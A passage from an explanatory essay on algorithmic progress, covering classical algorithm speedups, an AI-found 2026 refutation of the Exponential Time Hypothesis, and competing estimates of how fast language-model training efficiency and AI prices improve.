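| Integer programs, about 2001 to 2020 | 20× | 50× | 22% |

A forecaster who extended the earlier rate of software improvement for twenty years would have expected a roughly 1.5-million-fold gain, but the gain for linear programs was ninefold. Part of the difference arises because the earlier rate came from one exceptional case while the ninefold gain is an average, and part comes from a real slowdown after the best ideas of the 1990s were in use.

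Koch and colleagues think their figures considerably understate progress in software. Current solvers finish many problems in seconds that the old ones couldn't solve in any reasonable time, and a speedup can't be calculated when one of the two programs never finishes. Yudkowsky objected to the rate of algorithmic progress that Cotra used because of the same difficulty.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) avoided this problem by comparing which problems each program could solve. SAT (satisfiability) is the task of assigning true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use it to check chip designs, among other things. The experiment compared twenty-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers. The modern solvers did at least as well despite the older hardware, so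 two decades of better algorithms helped at least as much as two decades of better hardware.

In chess, the split between hardware and software gains is harder to measure because a program's strength is a rating, not a running time. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier study by Katja Grace estimated how many rating points a doubling of computer speed adds and credited software with the rest. For example, if each doubling adds 60 points, and speed doubles ten times while the best rating rises by 1,000, hardware accounts for 600 points and software for 400. Any error in the estimated value of a doubling therefore causes an error in software's share.

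Michael Hippke tested chess software more directly in *Measuring Hardware Overhang* (2020). He estimated how well Stockfish, a modern chess program, would play on slower machines, and found that it could have matched 1997's Deep Blue on a desktop computer from 1994. Modern software was worth about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress. Chess programs based on neural networks lost more of their strength on slow hardware, so their gain from better software depends on the computer as well as the problem.

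In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware in all the areas she studied, including SAT, chess, Go and physics simulations. She found that progress was fairly smooth from year to year, whereas Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps. Both findings can be right, because a working solver improves through dozens of small changes, few of which alter how the number of steps grows with n. Grace warned that her sample was probably optimistic, because people notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

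Algorithms and hardware have improved at surprisingly similar rates. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that this is because researchers always have plenty of ideas for algorithms but can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. If so, a slowdown in hardware would later slow algorithms too. Hanson also made a testable prediction. Since chips now gain speed mainly by doing more work in parallel, he expected parallel algorithms to keep improving while progress on serial ones slowed.

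### Accepting an approximate answer

All the families in Sherry and Thompson's study require the exact answer. But a delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route if it can quickly get one that is nearly as short. The Travelling Salesman Problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of places. Solving it exactly for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. One approximation algorithm can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes, and guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

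*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch et al., 2026) surveyed 118 problems and 332 approximation algorithms to see how often accepting an approximate answer allows a faster algorithm. For each problem, it compared the fastest exact method with the fastest approximate one at several problem sizes and error limits. Approximation brought an asymptotic gain for only about a fifth of the problems, and 85 to 90% had no noticeable speedup when the gain was spread over the years since the first algorithm.

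Where approximation helps, the gains can be enormous. Between a quarter and a third of the problems with no known polynomial-time exact algorithm have a polynomial-time approximate one. Other gains are more modest. A 1999 algorithm for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network gives answers that are at most two links too long. On a network of a million points, it needs about 200 times fewer steps than the usual exact methods, ignoring constant factors.

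Tolerating a larger error rarely helps. Only one of the 118 problems moved into a faster class when Li and colleagues allowed any reasonable error instead of a small constant one. Many problems also have no useful notion of a nearly correct answer, such as deciding whether two networks have the same structure.

Neural networks also compute approximate answers, so Li and colleagues infer that if few classical problems have fast approximations with a guaranteed limit on error, many functions that networks learn will probably lack such guarantees too. This is a reason to doubt the networks' reliability, but only a weak reason to doubt their usefulness, because a guarantee covers the worst possible input, and a method without one may still do well on the inputs that people have.

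### Lower bounds

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps, called a lower bound. For example, a list of 1,000 items can be in 1,000! different orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on), and in the worst case, comparing two items rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Any method that sorts by comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort needs at most 8,977, so no other such method can improve on its worst case by more than about 5%.

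About half of the classical problems already have algorithms that match a lower bound up to a constant factor, according to work that Li and colleagues cite. This helps to explain why so many families have stopped improving. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, uses the same fact as a reason to put a ceiling on algorithmic progress in AI. In the model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency S is multiplied by

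(log S_max − log S) ÷ (log S_max − log S_0),

where S_0 is the starting value and S_max the ceiling. With a ceiling of a million times the starting value, growth slows to half its original rate once efficiency has risen a thousandfold. Lower bounds make it plausible that a ceiling exists, but they don't help anyone to choose its height. They apply to exactly defined problems, and nobody has an exact definition of writing a good program or diagnosing a patient.

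For many harder problems, mathematicians have no strong lower bound. To prove one, they have to rule out every faster algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. The most famous case is whether P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, is the same as NP, the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. The question is still open, and *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that researchers don't yet have even a viable approach to it.

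Researchers therefore proved conditional bounds, which show that a problem needs a certain amount of time if some widely believed assumption is true. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the assumption behind many of these bounds, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. A stronger form is that, as the conditions get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2^n combinations.

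The main evidence for these hypotheses was a lack of progress, so they were a form of trend extrapolation. In the course notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) explains that after more than fifty years of effort, the best algorithms for such problems barely improved on brute force, so it seemed reasonable to conjecture that their running times were close to the best possible.

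### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis, and its strong form fell with it. Both companies published proofs that a computer had checked. OpenAI's algorithm solves SAT with conditions of any fixed length in about

2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

steps, where C is a constant, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The fraction log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. Human researchers soon simplified the argument. By late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary proof of 18 pages, for which they used ChatGPT extensively, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

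Fortnow lists several bounds that are no longer supported. One was that finding the largest clique (a group of points that are all linked to one another) in a network of n points takes exponential time. This bound is now false, because one can rewrite the problem as a SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to n and then apply the new algorithm.

The proofs of other bounds no longer hold, but the bounds may still be true. If the hypothesis had held, nobody could have found a clique of a given size k much faster than by the obvious method, which takes about n^k steps. The strong form implied that it takes nearly n² steps to search n long lists of zeros and ones for two that never have a one in the same position. The refutation has not produced a faster algorithm for either problem, but these hypotheses are no longer a reason to think that none exists.

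Bounds that don't rely on the hypothesis are unaffected. The limit on sorting is proved unconditionally, and many limits on approximation need only the assumption that P and NP differ. One of these applies to Set Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer much better than ln n times the optimum for n items, which is about 14 times the optimum for a million items.

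The best known algorithms for the Travelling Salesman Problem still take roughly 2^n steps for n stops. Programmers can translate the problem into 3-SAT, but this adds too many variables. If n stops became n² variables, for example, even a 3-SAT algorithm that took only 2^(0.01 × n²) steps would be slower than the existing algorithms for more than 100 stops.

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed the now-refuted hypothesis, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Some experts had expected the hypothesis to fail. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it publicly, told AFP that he felt vindicated, in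 an interview The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret*.

### Why programs did not become faster

In the same interview, Williams called the refutation "still a theoretical result", and Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone. The result is asymptotic, so it applies only when n is large enough. According to Interia, the new method becomes faster than exhaustive search only at about 10 million variables. Exhaustive search at that size takes 2^10,000,000 steps, so neither method would ever finish.

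Exhaustive search is also a weak baseline. In 1985 Monien and Speckenmeyer published an algorithm that takes about 1.618^n steps, as Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and later researchers reduced this to about 1.307^n, or 2^(0.39n). If the constant C were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the new algorithm's exponent would be about 0.97n for a million variables and 0.84n for a trillion, and it would fall below 0.39n only at around 10^168 variables.

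Worst-case results are also a poor guide to the difficulty of the formulas that engineers need to solve. Modern SAT solvers can handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables, because formulas that describe real chips and programs have regularities that the solvers can exploit. The steady progress that Fichte and colleagues measured came from exploiting these regularities better, while the worst-case bounds hardly improved.

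An AI-found attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, shows that a large gain can matter at one size but not at another. The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's estimates in July. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million, and Anthropic released code that recovers the key. For the largest version, it reduces the estimated number of elementary logic operations from 2^288 to 2^182, a far larger factor of about 10^32, but the attack remains impossible in practice.

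### Which trends a forecaster can extend

Progress on a single problem usually follows no trend. The algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's study had on average only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm, so a growth rate often describes one jump spread evenly over decades. A thousandfold gain that arrives all at once during a fifty-year record averages 15% a year, although the gain was not 15% in any year. A period of little progress is also weak evidence about what comes next, as the history of 3-SAT shows. In July 2026 researchers lowered the base of the best running time from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578, which saves about one step in a million for a formula of 100 variables. Three months later, the hypothesis that running times had to stay exponential had been refuted.

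Programs that many people use and improve, such as solvers and chess engines, have measurable trends in performance. These trends are the best candidates for extrapolation, but only for a few years at a time and for problems similar to the benchmark problems used to measure them. The rate of improvement can change quickly, as it has in linear programming, so a forecaster should measure it again before each forecast.

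Gains from better algorithms vary too much between problems to have a typical rate. The median depends on the chosen problem size, and the 14% of algorithm families with explosive growth would dominate any average. It makes more sense to estimate how likely a jump is. Sherry and Thompson calculate that between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm that took n² steps for a problem with n items had a 0.5% chance each year of being replaced by one that takes n steps, or about 14% over thirty years. For a problem with a million items, a forecaster who predicted no such jump in thirty years would be right about 86% of the time, and would otherwise underestimate the gain by a factor of a million.

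## Training language models with fewer operations

Unlike sorting a list, training a language model has no finishing point, because a slightly better prediction of the next word is nearly always possible. Researchers therefore choose a level of performance and estimate how many operations it takes to train a model that reaches it. Forecasters usually call the fall in that number over time algorithmic progress. Recent estimates of its speed range from 1.6× to 60× a year, largely because the studies hold different things fixed.

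### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. Some loss is unavoidable, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write. Researchers subtract that part and study how the rest shrinks as training compute grows.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to match an old method's result. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write this gain as a function f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) operations performs as well as the old method with C operations.

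Suppose that the old method reaches a loss of aC^(−α) with C operations and the new method reaches bC^(−β). The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The two methods match when

b × (C/f)^(−β) = a × C^(−α),

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same for every budget. The gain can be large even when the losses are close. If both exponents are 0.09 and the old method's loss is 10% higher than the new method's, f is 1.1^(1/0.09), or about 2.9, so the new method needs about a third of the operations.

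If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. With α at 0.067 and β at 0.093, each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by 1.9. Such a method is a scale-dependent improvement. Its gain has no single value, just as merge sort's advantage depends on the length of the list. On a small enough budget, it may be worse than the method it replaced.

### The first estimates

For an early estimate, Hernandez and Brown retrained popular open-source image classifiers. They found that the operations needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Cotra took her 16-month halving time from this study.

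The estimated rate of progress depends on the accuracy that researchers choose to match. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the number of operations needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's, but every 0.67 months for 88%, about the best at the time. A likely reason is that the first model to reach a new accuracy is seldom efficient, so the next few can quickly match it with fewer operations.

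For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied on published results instead of retraining. They collected the losses of about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, mostly from Wikipedia, and fitted a scaling law with an added term for time:

loss = A ÷ (N × e^(nt))^p + B ÷ (D × e^(dt))^q.

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the year. As methods improve, each parameter becomes more effective at the rate n and each token at the rate d. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so efficiency grows at the rate n + d. The fit implies that the operations needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

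A rate close to this one, compounded from 2014 to 2023, gives the study's most quoted figure, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, since no models in their data show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Their formula also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

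The economist Parker Whitfill describes a deeper problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in a given year, but some are ahead of others, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. This can bias the estimate of progress in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the regression attributes gains from the methods to the data and underestimates progress. If developers with better methods manage with less data, it overestimates progress.

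Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates. When true progress was 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% in one case and 93% in the other. The actual estimates suggest that the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data (q in the formula) at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. A regression that underestimates the effect of data attributes too much progress to the passage of time, and Whitfill calculates, as a first pass, that this overstated the growth rate ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, a tripling every year would become a gain of about 13% a year.

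The ninefold figure is weak because the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. But the criticism applies to almost every estimate that relies on published models, and experiments can avoid it.

### Looking for the sources of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000× improvement to particular inventions. They trained a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They then ran experiments called ablations, comparing modern components with older alternatives one at a time and measuring the difference in the operations needed to reach the same loss.

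| Modern component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW) | 1.67× |
| A newer way to mark the order of words (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the size of adjustments | under 1.05× |

The gains are modest, and they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate a 2017 Transformer and measured a difference of 1.33×, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55×. They suggest that modern components work well together, so a single old component does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original setting. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

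Moving from the leading design before 2017 to a modern Transformer improved training efficiency by 7.9× at this scale. Adding published estimates for three improvements that are hard to test in small models (better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token) raises the total to about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

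Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained a series of Transformers and a series of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the older design, which reads text one token at a time. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. Above an unavoidable loss of 1.9, the fitted curves were

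LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

The formula for f(C) with these numbers gives a gain of about 7× over an LSTM trained with 10^16 operations and about 26× over one trained with 10^18. The curves cross near 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. A Transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so later design changes hardly affected the slope.

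A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between parameters and data. Under a rule published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in proportion, which implies about 3.2 times as much of each. The 2020 rule was close to the best choice for the small models on which researchers had tested it, but it became more wasteful as models grew.

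Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gains are as follows.

| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure and equals 2.1× a year over eleven years. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With only 10^16 training operations, the gain over the same period could be as low as 20×, less than the 32× that doubling every two years gives in a decade.

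Even these totals depend on which model is assumed to use the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The published exponents reproduce the totals only if the new model uses it. An LSTM would then need more than a thousand times as many operations, or over 10^25, to match the new model. If the LSTM used the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 instead, the first two rows would together give a gain of about 230×, rather than the roughly 1,300× implied by the table.

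### One series of models, two rates of progress

Scale dependence has an odd effect on measured trends. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. All use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. They assume that this halves the operations needed at every compute budget.

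The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because training budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1× a year and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with each increase. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same models stay twice as efficient from year to year, so their rate of progress is zero. Both figures are correct, although nobody invents anything after the first year.

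Either baseline can give a sound forecast if the forecaster uses it consistently. Effective compute for this series grows 4.1 × 1.63, or about 6.7×, a year in LSTM operations and 4.1× a year in Transformer operations. The loss falls more slowly per LSTM operation, so both baselines predict the same loss for each model. The 63% annual gain in this series would stop at once if compute budgets stopped growing, so it is a mistake to treat it as a steady flow of new discoveries.

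For scale-dependent improvements, the algorithm term in the first section's identity depends partly on the hardware and spending terms, although the identity multiplies the three as if each could grow without the others. Using numbers from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for models at the growing frontier of compute, but about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. Most of the gain at constant compute came from a single invention, the Transformer.

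### How far small runs can be trusted

The main objection to the 3,360× figure is that it is extrapolated from tiny models. Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 regression study, points out in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations. The extrapolation therefore covers about five orders of magnitude, and the exponents might change over that range.

A small error in the exponents changes the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the 22,000× they were trying to explain. The first version of their paper put the total at 6,930×, twice the current figure.

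The LSTM's exponent is also less certain than the Transformer's. AI researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. An earlier study of speech data also found that Transformers scale better, so that finding is much better supported than the size of the gap.

They may understate how much the gain from mixtures of experts depends on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 operations, and the other 20× at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but if the gain does grow with compute, progress measured against ordinary Transformers would be above zero.

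### What the recent rates measure

Newer estimates cover models that people actually use, and most of them are higher.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to a 1,000-fold gain | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, NanoGPT | 1.6× | 15 | Small models with fixed data and a fixed loss |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3× | 6 | Loss on standard texts, 2012 to 2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× (1 to 50×) | 4 | Test scores of leading models |
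| Anson Ho | 10× (2 to 50×) | 3 | All stages of training, by judgement |
| MIRI | 16 to 60× | 2 to 2.5 | Catching up with a level already reached |

The lowest rate comes from a public competition. Since 2024, entrants have raced to train a model with about 124 million parameters, roughly the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that their methods and earlier gains since 2019 together amount to 1.6× a year. Every record is fully documented, which is rare in this field. But entrants can tune their methods to this one task, and some may not work on larger models.

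Gundlach notes that his experiments with LSTMs and Transformers also imply a gain of about 1.6× a year at 10^18 operations. But the two methods agree less well over 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover. The estimated total gain for that period is 2.85× from the experiments and 6.77× from the competition.

In the same study, nearly all the time that entrants have saved since 2024 came from using fewer operations. Everything else contributed only 1.1×, so counting operations misses little of that saving. Earlier savings of other kinds were larger. Training the largest GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes 10× of the fall to cheaper hardware and 3× to fewer operations, which leaves slightly more than 2× for better use of the chips. The 10× assumes the H100's peak speed for data with a pattern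 of zeros. With the ordinary peak, cheaper hardware accounts for about 5.5× and better use of the chips for roughly 4×.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress by a capability index, a single score that combines results from many tests. They first looked at families of Meta's Llama models. Each family used one training recipe at several sizes, so differences within it show what compute alone achieves. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. Leading models also gained 0.297 points a year beyond what their compute explained, which is worth

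e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6× a year in compute.

The division makes the result sensitive to which models are used. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The method also assumes that gains are the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, studied how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls. For each of several capability levels, its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16× reduction per year, and a weighted average is 60×. The author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

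A trend line fitted to only a few models can give an extreme rate of progress. Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

Developers can also catch up more easily by training a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. Studies typically don't count the operations used to train the large model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation does little to help developers surpass the best existing model, so catch-up rates should be used to forecast how soon many developers will be able to match today's best models, not how quickly the frontier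 will advance.

Ho's own estimate of 10× a year is a judgement based on these studies, with an allowance for the later stages of training, on which little data is public. One direct comparison implies a lower figure of 2 to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

Similar rates don't necessarily confirm one another either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published estimates with halving times of 6 to 8 months and argues that they agree by coincidence, since two are about training and the third is about the cost of running finished models. For leading models, this evidence seems to best support a rate of progress between 3× and 10× a year. More data supports the low end, but that data stops in 2023.

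### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If training efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but Ho sees no changes in design large enough to explain such a gain. He thinks better training data may account for much of it.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), argues most directly that better training data accounts for most algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Developers trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, and Qwen3 on large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and other subjects that tests cover. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which he estimates came mostly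 from AI developers. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and suggests getting some by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained each model with up to 10^19 operations and tested it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using the newest data was equivalent to using 12.0× as much compute, and using the newest recipe was equivalent to 3.7×, or 1.51× and 1.24× a year.

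The two gains overlap, as the components in the ablations did. Multiplied together they would give 44×, but the measured joint improvement was 1.57× a year, or about 15× in six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a fixed number of points for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but gains that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute.

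This is the best evidence so far that data mattered more than design, but it covers only small models and one set of tests. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from carefully chosen text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped in small training runs and hurt in large ones. The results also depend on the tests. Models trained on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on an older collection of web pages, probably because the tests consist of everyday English questions. Patel and Han add that many design changes mainly made it possible to train very large models without failures, a benefit that doesn't show up at 10^19 operations.

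Karpathy's replication matched the smallest GPT-2 with about a tenth of the training tokens but, according to Gundlach, OpenAI had probably shown its model the same text many times. Gundlach estimates that better text accounted for a factor of 2 to 4, and that the rest came from using text more sensibly. Including all these gains would raise his rate from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year.

Data probably explains less of the 22,000× than of the higher recent rates. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study measured how well models predict Wikipedia and newspaper text. Training on mathematics and coding exercises does little to improve those predictions, but it greatly improves the test scores behind the 6× and 60× rates. Rates from test scores should therefore hold best for skills that developers can test and write exercises for.

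Gains from data may also follow a different course from gains in design. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting from a fixed archive can improve a dataset only so much. Artificial text and practice tasks for reinforcement learning don't have that limit, but the experiment didn't include them.

### Time, compute or research effort

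Training compute, research spending and the number of researchers all grew while methods improved, so it is hard to tell from a regression on past models which of them mattered. A yearly rate of progress leaves out all three and suggests that methods improve as time passes, so a forecast based on it may be wrong once one of them stops growing.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and added up the operations used in the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations to develop, because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic and researchers could check them without training a model.

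For the rest, the operations used grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38×), much faster than the price of computing fell. New ideas might need larger experiments, or researchers might just have used the larger machines they had. Barnett also asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under strict limits. About half used no more operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, and about half used no more computing power than eight H100s provide.

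On this evidence, a shortage of compute would slow discovery but not stop it. The compute needed for discovery could be higher than this evidence suggests, since published papers leave out failed experiments and later tests at large scale. It could also be lower, since researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully.

Compute affects both how much a new method helps and how well researchers can tell which methods are worth scaling up. Researchers discovered the Transformer with a modest budget, but most of its estimated gain appeared only when developers trained much larger models. Small experiments may also fail to show which ideas are worth scaling up. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and said that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale.

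Compute isn't the whole explanation either. Ho observed in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't account for. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use research effort as the driver. They combine researchers, computing power for experiments and AI systems that help with research into one measure of effort. If effort and efficiency both grow steadily, then

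return to research = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort,

with both rates on a logarithmic scale. They assume that efficiency triples each year and so does effort, based on the growth of AI companies' staff and of the stock of chips. The return is then ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1, which means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. If the growth of effort slowed to 1.3× a year, progress in methods would eventually slow to 1.3× a year as well.

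This calculation is uncertain because the past rates of efficiency gains are uncertain. With the same growth in effort, gains of 10× a year would imply a return of 2.1, while gains of 1.6× a year would imply a return of 0.4. Effort is also getting harder to measure as AI systems take over more of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

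If AI systems speed up research enough, progress could accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research effort by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Over a gain of 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the effect, but they expect the percentage to rise. Such an acceleration would make any rate measured before 2026 too low.

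A forecaster who expects training budgets and research spending to keep growing at their recent pace can reasonably assume that training efficiency for leading models will keep improving by 3 to 10× a year for the next few years. If training budgets stopped growing, a more cautious starting point would be the constant-compute estimates of about 1.6× a year for methods alone, or 2.2× with better data. However, these estimates come from small models and leave out the later stages of training. A thousandfold gain would take 9 to 15 years at these rates, compared with 3 to 6 years at the higher ones.

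## The falling price of a fixed AI result

Estimates of training efficiency depend on how many operations a developer used, and companies seldom publish that number. Prices are easier to find. Companies sell access to language models by the token, so anyone can track the price of reaching a given test score. Epoch AI lists GPT-3.5 at $20 per million tokens in November 2022, with a score of 65% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. By October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B scored 75% and cost $0.07 per million tokens, about 285 times less.

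The price of an answer has three parts:

price = tokens per answer × cost per token × markup.

Better chips, better software and smaller models all reduce the cost per token, and a model that reasons more concisely needs fewer tokens. The price of a fixed result reflects all of these gains together, and measuring it doesn't require counting operations. But it also reflects the markup, the ratio of price to cost, which can change for purely commercial reasons.

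The price of a token is a poor substitute for the price of a fixed result, because it leaves out how good the answers are. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or fall 1.9× and 1.6× a year. But an economy model of 2026 is much better than one of 2024. Indexes of spending are even harder to interpret. One index of what customers pay for tokens fell almost 20% from its high in May 2026, but it mixes prices with usage. The Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI's pricing power looks fragile* (2026) points out that such a fall can mean that customers have switched to cheaper models.

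### Measuring the price of a test score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest token prices from archived Artificial Analysis web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. The tests were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models.

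For each test they fitted

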